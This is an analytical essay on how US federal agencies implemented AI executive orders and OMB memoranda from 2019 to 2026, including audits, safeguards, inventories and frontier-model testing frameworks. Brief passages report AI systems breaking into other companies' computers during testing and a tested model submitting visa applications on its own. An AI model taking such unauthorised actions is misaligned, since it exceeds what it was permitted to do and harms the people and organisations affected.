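Federal agencies have received two large batches of instructions about their own use of AI. The first was Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act, and many of its deadlines fell after Trump left office. The second came with Biden's Order 14110 in October 2023, when the White House put a senior aide in charge of following up. Researchers audited agencies' responses to both batches. Comparing those responses helps test whether leadership attention affects how agencies carry out AI rules, but ChatGPT, new technical guidance and clearer instructions also arrived between the two batches and could account for some of the difference.

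### The first batch

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, divided the three earlier instruments into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that officials had carried out each one. They counted a requirement with a due date as implemented if the product existed, even if it was late. They counted one without a due date, such as an instruction to make AI research a budget priority, if public information strongly suggested that agencies were following it. Where agencies did not have to report publicly, or their reports were unclear, the researchers marked the requirement as unknown.

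Their abstract says they could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements, but the share was about 27 per cent. The paper's summary table gives the implemented share as 16 per cent, while the text and appendix give 27, so the table's first and last column headings seem to be swapped. The text counts 11 requirements as implemented, 7 as not implemented and 26 as unknown, a total of 44. The appendix lists 12 as implemented, which brings the total to 45.

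| Instrument | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |
| Only requirements with a due date | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

"Unknown" is the most common result, so the audit cannot show that agencies ignored most of the requirements. The clearest failures are under the Act, where officials had met none of the four dated requirements. Two of these were OMB's memorandum on AI and the agency plans that depended on it. The other two were assigned to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. OPM had to send Congress a plan for a new AI job category by May 2021, then create the category and estimate each agency's need for AI staff by July 2022.

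Order 13859 had also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan describing their authority over AI and how they might use it. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 Lawrence and colleagues could find them at only 5 of an estimated 41 agencies subject to the requirement. The White House committee responsible for deciding which agencies had to publish a plan released no list, and a member whom the researchers asked did not answer. Some of the other 36 agencies may therefore not have been required to publish one.

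Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The Department of Energy's plan, which contained only the word "None" in every section, suggests that expertise was not the main obstacle to publishing a plan, since any agency could have written that one. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had already been working on an AI strategy, listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI. Expertise may matter more for the quality of a plan than for whether one exists.

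They also suggest that agencies may put less effort into policies they do not expect to last. This could apply to Order 13960, which Trump signed after losing the 2020 election. It does not explain the Act well, because the Act is a statute and has the worst implementation record of the three.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

The second batch seems to have gone much better. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 requirements of Order 14110 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear product. All 13 concerned management and staffing, so the review did not cover the order's provisions on AI companies, including a reporting duty for developers.

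Several of the 13 requirements were easy to meet. Five required officials only to convene a group or consider an option. For example, the board that advises on federal money for modernising technology had to consider giving priority to AI projects, and GAO accepted officials' account that members had discussed this at two meetings. GAO also gave full credit for late and unfinished work. A framework for speeding up security approvals of AI cloud services was due in January 2024 but came out on 27 June. GAO gave OMB full credit for its instructions on AI inventories, although OMB had issued them months before the order and had only drafted an update.

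These choices explain some of the gap between the audits, but probably not all of it. The 26 dated requirements in the first batch are the closest match to GAO's sample. Lawrence and colleagues also accepted late work, but could confirm only 7 of the 26. GAO interviewed officials and saw internal documents, so it might have settled many of the 12 unknown cases. If officials had completed all 12, the total would be 19 out of 26, or 73 per cent, which would still leave seven failures, including OMB's memorandum, in a group of tasks much like those that agencies later completed.

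### One memorandum, two deadlines

Tracking that memorandum through both batches avoids most of the problem of comparing different tasks. Lawrence and colleagues give October 2021 as the Act's deadline for it. Order 14110 then gave OMB until March 2024 to issue guidance on much the same subject. OMB published M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, 150 days after Biden signed the order and about 29 months after the Act's deadline. The memorandum, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cites both the Act and the order as its basis.

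The clearest difference was that the White House had begun to take an interest. OMB's task had not become smaller. The order listed nine things that the guidance had to cover, including a chief AI officer at every agency, governance boards at the largest ones, and minimum safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Biden had been president since before the first deadline, and OMB had been responsible throughout.

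Order 14110 set up a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies and made the deputy chief of staff for policy its chair. Bruce Reed, who held that post, had been Biden's chief of staff during part of the vice presidency, so agencies had good reason to believe that he spoke for the president. GAO's report mentions the office but doesn't name Reed. It says that the council met every four to six weeks and that the same office organised a task force on hiring AI specialists, which met weekly at first.

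GAO's report does not record what anyone asked at these meetings, so it does not show whether Reed followed up on this memorandum in particular. The council could have met only three to five times before OMB finished, and it had about 150 requirements to cover. If Reed's attention made the difference, much of it probably reached OMB through aides who could invoke his name.

OMB had also started work before the order. In May 2023 the White House announced that OMB would publish draft guidance that summer, and OMB released it on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. Whoever wrote the 150-day deadline probably knew that OMB could meet it. The White House missed its informal target for the draft but met the formal deadline for the final version. Perhaps the formal deadline and a chair to check on it helped, or perhaps OMB only needed a few more months.

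### Whether ChatGPT explains it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI was soon in the news every day. The guidance was already a year late by then, but few people outside government had noticed. ChatGPT could therefore explain both the White House's promise in May 2023 and the order itself.

Public interest alone did not get the guidance finished. OMB's draft was out for comment but not final when GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) appeared, a year after ChatGPT's release. OPM's AI job category is a rough comparison. The same Act required it, it was also overdue, and ChatGPT had drawn at least as much attention to AI staffing as to AI purchasing. Order 14110 gave OPM four of the tasks in GAO's sample, on hiring and pay, but they did not include the job category. GAO found in December 2023 that OPM had not created it, and in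 July 2025 it was still missing from GAO's list of completed recommendations.

That pattern is consistent with public interest having helped mainly the tasks that the White House took up. But this is a single comparison, and the job category may have come to seem less necessary because in December 2023 OPM let agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual competition, under existing job categories.

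ChatGPT probably caused much of the White House's attention to AI, so the two are not really competing explanations. The bottleneck argument depends only on Reed's follow-up having mattered, whatever prompted it. But a government that passes an AI rule when few people are paying attention to AI cannot count on a product launch to interest its leaders two years later.

Technical progress is a separate explanation. In January 2023 NIST published a framework for managing AI risks, which gave OMB material that was not available in 2021. OMB could have written some guidance without it, as the Act's deadline implied, but minimum safeguards would have been harder to draft.

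### The agencies' turn

M-24-10 gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 per cent, had published one or the other by October 2024, compared with 12 per cent for the plans under Order 13859. Both Stanford studies relied on public evidence, so this improvement does not depend on GAO's more generous way of counting.

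The two percentages describe different groups, since the earlier one includes many small independent regulators and the later one covers only large agencies. Of all 266 agencies that Wang and colleagues examined, just 55 had published a plan or statement. The fairest comparison uses the 15 cabinet departments, which appear in both studies. Three had published a plan by November 2022, and all 15 had by October 2024. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 met the deadline and the other five were only weeks late.

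Clearer instructions must account for some of this improvement. M-24-10 applied to agencies generally and required those with no AI to say so, which meant that a missing response could no longer be taken as a sign that an agency had nothing to report. The template, due date and web address cannot explain the improvement, because OMB had supplied them for the earlier plans too.

Money explains less than leadership attention does. Wang and colleagues found that 65 per cent of agencies did not ask Congress for specific AI funding for the 2025 fiscal year. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its digital and AI office, but the other agencies that made requests asked for an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officers. An uncertain budget may have discouraged requests. Even so, most agencies seem to have written their plans with existing staff, and 89 per cent of publicly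 named chief AI officers held another senior post.

The plans' contents show the shortage of money and staff more clearly. Two-thirds of the 42 plans named obstacles to the responsible use of AI, most often a lack of resources. While 37 mentioned an internal board to govern AI, only 14 described safeguards and oversight for generative AI, which produces text or images, and 9 explained how these would work. FedScoop's *Stanford report* quotes the researchers' concern, based on interviews with chief AI officers, that fast deadlines were feeding "a culture of compliance theater". One officer thought the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. Follow-up from the White House had produced the plans, but staff can do little with a plan that doesn't explain how a safeguard works.

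### What outlasted Order 14110

When Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, Reed's council lost its legal basis. M-24-10 did not lapse automatically, because it also rested on the AI in Government Act. Just Security pointed out soon afterwards that agencies still had to publish AI inventories under statute and Trump's 2020 order. The minimum safeguards had been in force for only seven weeks. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* gives their start date as 1 December 2024, with extensions for agencies that had applied by mid-October.

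That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept the chief AI officers, yearly inventories, compliance plans and minimum safeguards. OMB based these requirements on two statutes, the AI in Government Act and a 2022 law on federal AI use, and on two of Trump's orders. M-24-10 had relied on the same two statutes, so OMB could drop Biden's order as a legal basis without rebuilding the policy.

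M-25-21 narrowed the safeguards. Biden's memorandum, M-24-10, had separate protected categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. The new memorandum merged them into one category, "high-impact" AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. FedScoop reported that the examples of high-impact uses no longer mentioned election integrity or copying someone's voice or likeness without consent. M-25-21 also gave agencies another year to comply, until 3 April 2026, which was 16 months after the deadline in M-24-10.

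The safeguards remained after the order had ended and the aide who oversaw it had left, which weakens the strongest version of the attention argument. The statute required some guidance but not minimum safeguards this extensive, so the officials who revised the memorandum must have thought them worth keeping, or at least not worth a fight to remove.

### The inventories

The yearly inventory of AI uses has lasted longest. Order 13960 introduced it, and Congress later wrote it into law. In 2022, according to Lawrence and colleagues, 23 of 49 agencies known to use AI had published no inventory. Published inventories also left out well-known systems. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the face recognition that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although Customs and Border Protection had a public website about it.

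Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 agencies that reported AI uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 uses, up 105 per cent from 1,757 a year earlier. ExecutiveGov's *OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth in federal AI use* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which would make the increase about 69 per cent. Either way, reporting grew after the administration that had pressed for it left office.

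More reporting does not necessarily mean better compliance, since agencies are also using more AI. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings whether better compliance or greater use explained the 2025 rise, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown greatly. The entries are also often thin, and Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes them for typically giving only a one-sentence description.

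An inventory is well suited to surviving in this way because it recurs on a fixed date, it requires few resources, and outsiders can see at once if it is missing. Its survival also fits Matland's prediction for administrative tasks.

### The April 2026 deadline

The safeguards for high-impact AI were more demanding. An agency had to test a system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, provide a fail-safe, and let those affected appeal. It had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on enquiries to 28 agencies and the inventories they had posted by mid-April.

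| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported safeguards for all their high-impact uses | Veterans Affairs (90 uses), Labor (1) |
| Withdrew high-impact uses | Veterans Affairs took four out of operation; State retired one |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy (two Microsoft Copilot tools), Environmental Protection Agency (a records system) |
| Still had gaps | NASA had no independent review; State gave no details of an appeal process for two uses |
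| Reported no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

The threat of having to switch a system off seems to have had some effect, since several agencies withdrew uses of AI instead of leaving them without safeguards. Others avoided the requirements by no longer labeling a use high-impact. Some of those changes were probably right, as it is hard to see why a general office assistant such as Copilot should always count as high-impact. But the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether the label applies.

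Agencies hardly used waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system draws less notice than waiving a rule for it. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that a chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish it. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact.

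Among the late agencies, the Department of Homeland Security had the most sensitive system, an app called Mobile Fortify that its immigration officers use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. FedScoop reported that officers were already using the app in January 2026, although the department had not finished assessing its impact. They were still using it in April. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute, which may explain some of the delay, but it had known about the deadline for a year. It did not post its updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop.

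Immigration enforcement was one of Trump's highest priorities, so leaders were paying attention to the programme that used the app, but that attention does not seem to have extended to the safeguards. Pressure to make arrests even gives officials a reason to keep a useful tool running while the paperwork is unfinished. Veterans Affairs had far more high-impact systems, many of them medical, and reported safeguards for all of them. Hospitals are used to testing equipment before they rely on it, which may have helped as much as any instruction from leaders.

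### Who decides what counts as high-impact

In April, the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general disagreed in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency was testing a Palantir system to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The system was not in the inventory, and managers said it was not high-impact even though it could flag a loan as fraudulent. The agency had also not finished its AI strategy or convened its AI governance board. Managers said they had concentrated on computer infrastructure and networks. The agency accepted all six recommendations, but the inspector general will close them only after seeing evidence of action.

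A high-level official can also follow up on a rule to narrow it. In August 2026 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies that most uses of AI in hiring were not high-impact, including tools that help evaluate applicants. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is "a principal basis" for an employment decision. OPM reasoned that AI is generally not the principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence and the tool's logic before adopting its result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer, who said that "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the safeguards to any use of AI in hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the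 job.

Kupor's memo gave agencies the kind of clear answer from above that can unblock a stalled rule, and in effect exempted many tools from testing and monitoring. The exemption depends on officials having time to review the AI's work properly. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If hiring offices are as short of staff, some will rely on a review that nobody has time to do.

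## Frontier AI provisions with and without a champion

Rules on the government's own use of AI bind officials who already answer to the president. Provisions on frontier models also depend on a few companies and on the few officials who can judge what those companies build, so they are likely to need a senior champion more often. In 2026 the White House followed up on some frontier provisions within weeks and did not follow up on others. Comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of what difference a champion makes.

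### Five predictions

If leadership attention is the bottleneck, a provision that nobody senior pursues should go wrong in predictable ways.

| Prediction for a provision without a champion | Why the bottleneck argument implies it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance is late or missing | Several agencies must agree on a text and nobody makes them | Guidance arrives on time although nobody senior asked for it |
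| It gets no money of its own | Leaders decide which tasks get staff and funds | The agency obtains a budget for it without a senior sponsor |
| Agencies comply on paper only | Officials expect no questions beyond whether a document exists | Outside reviewers find that conduct changed |
| Disputes stay unsettled | Only someone above both sides can give a ruling | The agencies reach a bargain by themselves |
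| The next order leaves it out | Drafters include what the people around them ask for | A new order or memo keeps it by name |

These predictions can support the claim that champions matter only if provisions with champions do better on the same points. Two of the predictions already have exceptions among the rules for agencies. Many agencies wrote thin compliance plans in 2024 while Reed's council was following up, so paper compliance happens with a champion too. OMB kept the minimum safeguards in 2025 after Reed had left, so a provision can survive into the next memo without a champion.

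The test is also unreliable if researchers look for the champion after they know the outcome. Almost any official who attended the right meetings can pass for a champion once a provision succeeds, while a stalled provision will seem to have had none. Researchers have to identify the champion from what someone did after the provision was adopted.

### A reporting rule that ran out of time

Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In late January 2024, as the 90 days ran out, the White House announced that the department had begun to compel reports.

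The department also set out to write a lasting regulation, because a one-off survey is easy to stop. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one on 11 September 2024. The rule would have required quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. Comments closed on 11 October, and the department had published no final rule when Trump rescinded Order 14110 about three months later. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, treats the rescission as a signal that the administration wanted lighter regulation, and the new officials had little reason to finish the proposal.

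It is hard to say this provision lacked a champion, since Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, publicly backed the proposal and Reed's council oversaw the order as a whole. Neither fact proves that anyone pressed the bureau for a final text. But the rule's main problem was timing, because the bureau took more than ten months just to publish the proposal. Pressure from senior officials in early 2024 might have saved the rule, though the bureau may also have needed those months to learn from its survey what to ask.

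Order 14409 contains no reporting duty, as the last of the five predictions would suggest, but it does not forbid one. The Federal Register text disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and a duty to report is none of those. Reporting returned in a looser form in October 2026, when the new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The instruction seems to depend on the companies' cooperation, although some states have passed their own laws on frontier developers.

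### Safety conditions in grants

Grants are a clearer case of a subject that no senior official took up. Federal agencies committed more than $239 billion in discretionary grants in 2024, and some of that money goes to states, police forces, schools and clinics to build or use AI. An agency can attach conditions when it announces a grant competition, but can rarely add them once funding has begun.

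In *One Bad NOFO?* (the acronym stands for "notice of funding opportunity"), Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 grant announcements from 2009 to 2024. They searched the texts for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 matches by hand and kept 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Nine of these set explicit guardrails. For example, the Library of Congress barred grant winners from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. The Energy Department asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for treating polluted water.

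Nine of the 407 announcements, about 2 per cent, had explicit guardrails. That share makes the gap look worse than it is, because more than a hundred of the announcements funded education or careers in AI, where a safety condition would have little to apply to. A fairer base is the 25 announcements that Bateyko and Levy found in settings like those OMB treats as high-impact. In one, the Justice Department's research arm sought tools to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. At least 16 of the 25 had no explicit guardrail, and the true number is probably higher because several of the nine guardrails concerned matters such as teaching materials. The data leave out defence and intelligence agencies, as well as two of the largest research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

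OMB's M-24-10 expressly exempted grants from its AI safeguards, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them when it consulted on the draft. Bateyko and Levy infer that the exemption was deliberate, particularly because the same administration did put biosecurity conditions on grants, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA. OMB suggested that agencies could apply the AI safeguards to grants voluntarily. Bateyko and Levy found two passing mentions of grants in 22 agencies' compliance plans. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, also left grants out.

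There are reasonable grounds for leaving conditions out. Grant recipients have told Congress that extra paperwork can keep small applicants from competing, and an AI tool may play too small a part in a project to justify the paperwork. OMB may have weighed this and decided against conditions. In that case the omission was deliberate, and a champion would have argued for conditions and lost.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development changed its grant terms after a scandal. It had given public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime, and reporters found that some were using facial recognition and recordings to track tenants and justify evictions. When members of Congress asked the department to step in, it answered that the officials had broken no rule. It then banned automated surveillance in later grants. Outside pressure was enough because the department could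 rewrite its own grant announcement. OMB would have had to write a rule for the 38 or more federal bodies that make such grants, and no official seems to have pushed for that.

No government-wide rule ever required AI conditions in grants, so their absence is not a failure of implementation. The bottleneck argument applies here only at an earlier stage, when an idea has supporters outside government but nobody inside with the authority to adopt it.

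### The testing centre that the June order left out

CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it in June 2025 and moved its emphasis from safety towards security and competitiveness. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, assigned the centre several tasks by name, including testing frontier models for national security risks. At that point it seemed to have survived the change of president rather well.

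Things were much less settled by the spring of 2026. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. In May the centre announced its three newest testing agreements. Soon afterwards, while the White House was still drafting the June order, the centre was told to withdraw the announcement, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

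Order 14409 then gave the centre no role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on frontier models, and must consult the Commerce Secretary on it through the director of NIST. But NIST is not on the list of officials to consult when the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, so the government's civilian testers had no named part in choosing the threshold for testing. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security firm HackerOne who formerly worked in the Obama administration, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was "being reduced or simply redefined".

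Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Lutnick invited two White House officials in about April to manage the centre jointly with him. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Three senior officials therefore shared responsibility for CAISI when the order omitted it. That may partly explain the omission, much as India's rural jobs scheme worked worse where officials answered to several politicians. Or the White House may simply have regarded hacking as a job for the NSA.

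In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, even though the order had not named it.

The predictions are least accurate on funding. The centre has a dedicated budget of $10 million a year, though this is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it. The table applies all five predictions to the three provisions.

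| Prediction | Reporting rule | Conditions in grants | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing guidance | Yes, no final rule | Yes, OMB exempted grants | Mixed: tasks in the 2025 plan, none in the 2026 order |
| No money of its own | Unknown | Unknown | No, but the budget is small |
| Paper compliance | No sign of it | Does not apply, as OMB required nothing | Unknown, since test results are unpublished |
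| Unsettled disputes | Unknown | No, OMB decided the question | Yes, between the White House and Commerce |
| Left out of the next order or memo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Omission from the next order or memo is the only entry that holds in all three columns, and it would also be expected if a president disagreed with a provision or an office had considered and rejected it. Four cells are unknown. The only provision that clearly lacked a champion is the one on grants, which was never a requirement. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of neglect than they appear to be in a list of stalled AI safety measures.

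### What White House attention produced in 2026

The White House became much more interested in frontier models after April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. An order on AI and cybersecurity was ready by 21 May, and technology executives planned to attend the signing, but Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

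Twelve days later he signed Order 14409 without a ceremony. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, O'Brien (2026) could not establish at the time how far the two texts differed. The 30-day limit on examining a model was shorter than some in the industry had expected. FedScoop (2026) reported that when Senator Mark Warner questioned Bessent the next day, Bessent denied that the White House had scaled the order back from earlier drafts. The lack of a ceremony makes it unlikely that he signed the order just for the announcement.

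The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks from the order, along with their due dates. The table below splits CISA's task in two because the evidence differs for each half. Scores are based on the date of a public announcement. "Unknown" means the announcements and press reports cited here give no outcome, though the agency may well have finished the task.

| Task in Order 14409 | Lead | Due in 2026 | Score |
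|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Unknown |
| Prioritise the cyber defence of the military's own systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | Unknown |
| Issue directives on the defence of civilian agencies' systems | CISA | 2 July | Done, 10 June |
| Widen access to AI defence tools, including for states, hospitals and banks | CISA | 2 July | Unknown |
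| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July | Late, announced 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | 2 July | Unknown |
| Set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Two days late |
| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Two days late, text unpublished |
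| Expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Unknown |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted hacking | Attorney General | None | Unknown |

The one task finished early probably had a head start. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said at a conference on 4 June that a binding directive implementing the order would come out that week (*CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week*, from Daily Security Review). The directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June tells agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them postpone the rest. It updates two directives from 2019 and 2021, so CISA's staff probably began it by 2 June.

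The clearinghouse is more informative because it might easily have stalled. It was new, needed several departments to work together, and came with no new money. But the White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), six weeks after the signing and 12 days after the deadline, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War carrying it out. The White House said it was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities and deciding which patches should come first (CyberScoop, 2026), so the clearinghouse may have existed in some form before the announcement.

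Bessent is the obvious candidate for champion. He had warned the banks in April, his department led the task, and he defended the order before the Senate, but no public account describes what he asked his staff to do in June. The case shows that a department can start such a body within weeks without a new appropriation, which is evidence that a lack of money is not the main obstacle at launch. Money may matter more once the body is running, because finding and checking vulnerabilities across hospitals, banks and utilities requires skilled people for years. The only evidence of its early work comes from the White House itself.

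On Monday 3 August a White House official said the administration had settled the details of its tests of models' hacking abilities. The deadline had been that Saturday, so the statement was only technically late. Recent events had also helped. Rozen (2026) notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests. But the administration had set the deadline two months earlier, so the incidents cannot explain why it chose that date.

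The White House did not disclose the framework, how it would measure a model's abilities or when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can therefore confirm that officials announced a framework, but not that it requires a serious test. The prediction about paper compliance is that provisions without a champion will leave this uncertainty.

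A national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June set further deadlines. According to Axios, security agencies had until October to set up a joint testing partnership with frontier companies and develop standard methods for testing national security AI systems. They also had 120 days to review how they buy models, and the Defense Department had three months to update its directive on autonomous weapons. These outcomes are also unknown, which is less surprising for military and intelligence work.

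### The accord gets its dates

The September accord shows more directly what a senior official's follow-up can add. It contained four commitments and no dates when Trump and the six companies signed it on 29 September. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), with Clayton in charge. The force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

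The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The 120 days run until mid-February 2027, so the force's own work is not yet late.

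In early November, the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the accord. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, Clayton and his vice chairs met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
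|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A staff team that watches over the safety of its models; a contract with an outside auditor; a public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls; an attempt to convene independent board members to check compliance |

None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December, so compliance could not yet be assessed, but the meeting is a fair example of leadership attention. A named official with direct access to the president returned to an agreement after its adoption, brought the parties together and left with deadlines that outsiders can check. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

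How much weight the accord carries is debatable. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalty for a company that misses a date. Companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its commitment in full and receive no findings for a year. Setting deadlines only for the easy steps would make paper compliance more likely.

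### What the attention cost

Trump stopped a draft on frontier models that he thought might slow American companies, and the order he signed instead made participation voluntary for developers. Supporters of compulsory testing would say his attention weakened the rule, or at least kept it weak, while people who feared that regulation would slow useful research would call it good judgement. A leader's follow-up moves a provision towards what that leader wants, which in 2026 meant fast work on voluntary terms.

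Close presidential involvement also allows last-minute changes by anyone who can reach the president. O'Brien gives Trump's own explanation for cancelling the May signing and does not attribute the decision to an adviser. Still, one person's reaction to a draft undid weeks of preparation on the day of the event. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that a gap could open between the administration's AI policy and its implementation. He cited the departure of skilled staff and the president's readiness to change direction, which makes policy harder to predict. Agencies that expect another change have a reason to wait before assigning staff.

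Under the order's voluntary terms, a developer can refuse to hand over a model, but it cannot stop the NSA from assessing one and labelling it a covered frontier model. Officials can also decide whether to share the assessment. "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the order but feared that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Published criteria would ease that worry, because a company could point to them if officials treated it worse than a rival.

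Instead the criteria stayed secret. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised it (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Nobody can sue under Order 14409, so such a challenge has to rest on another law. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, since hackers might learn from them what to try. The case is weaker for the rest of the framework, such as the rules on who may see a company's model and what happens after a bad result.

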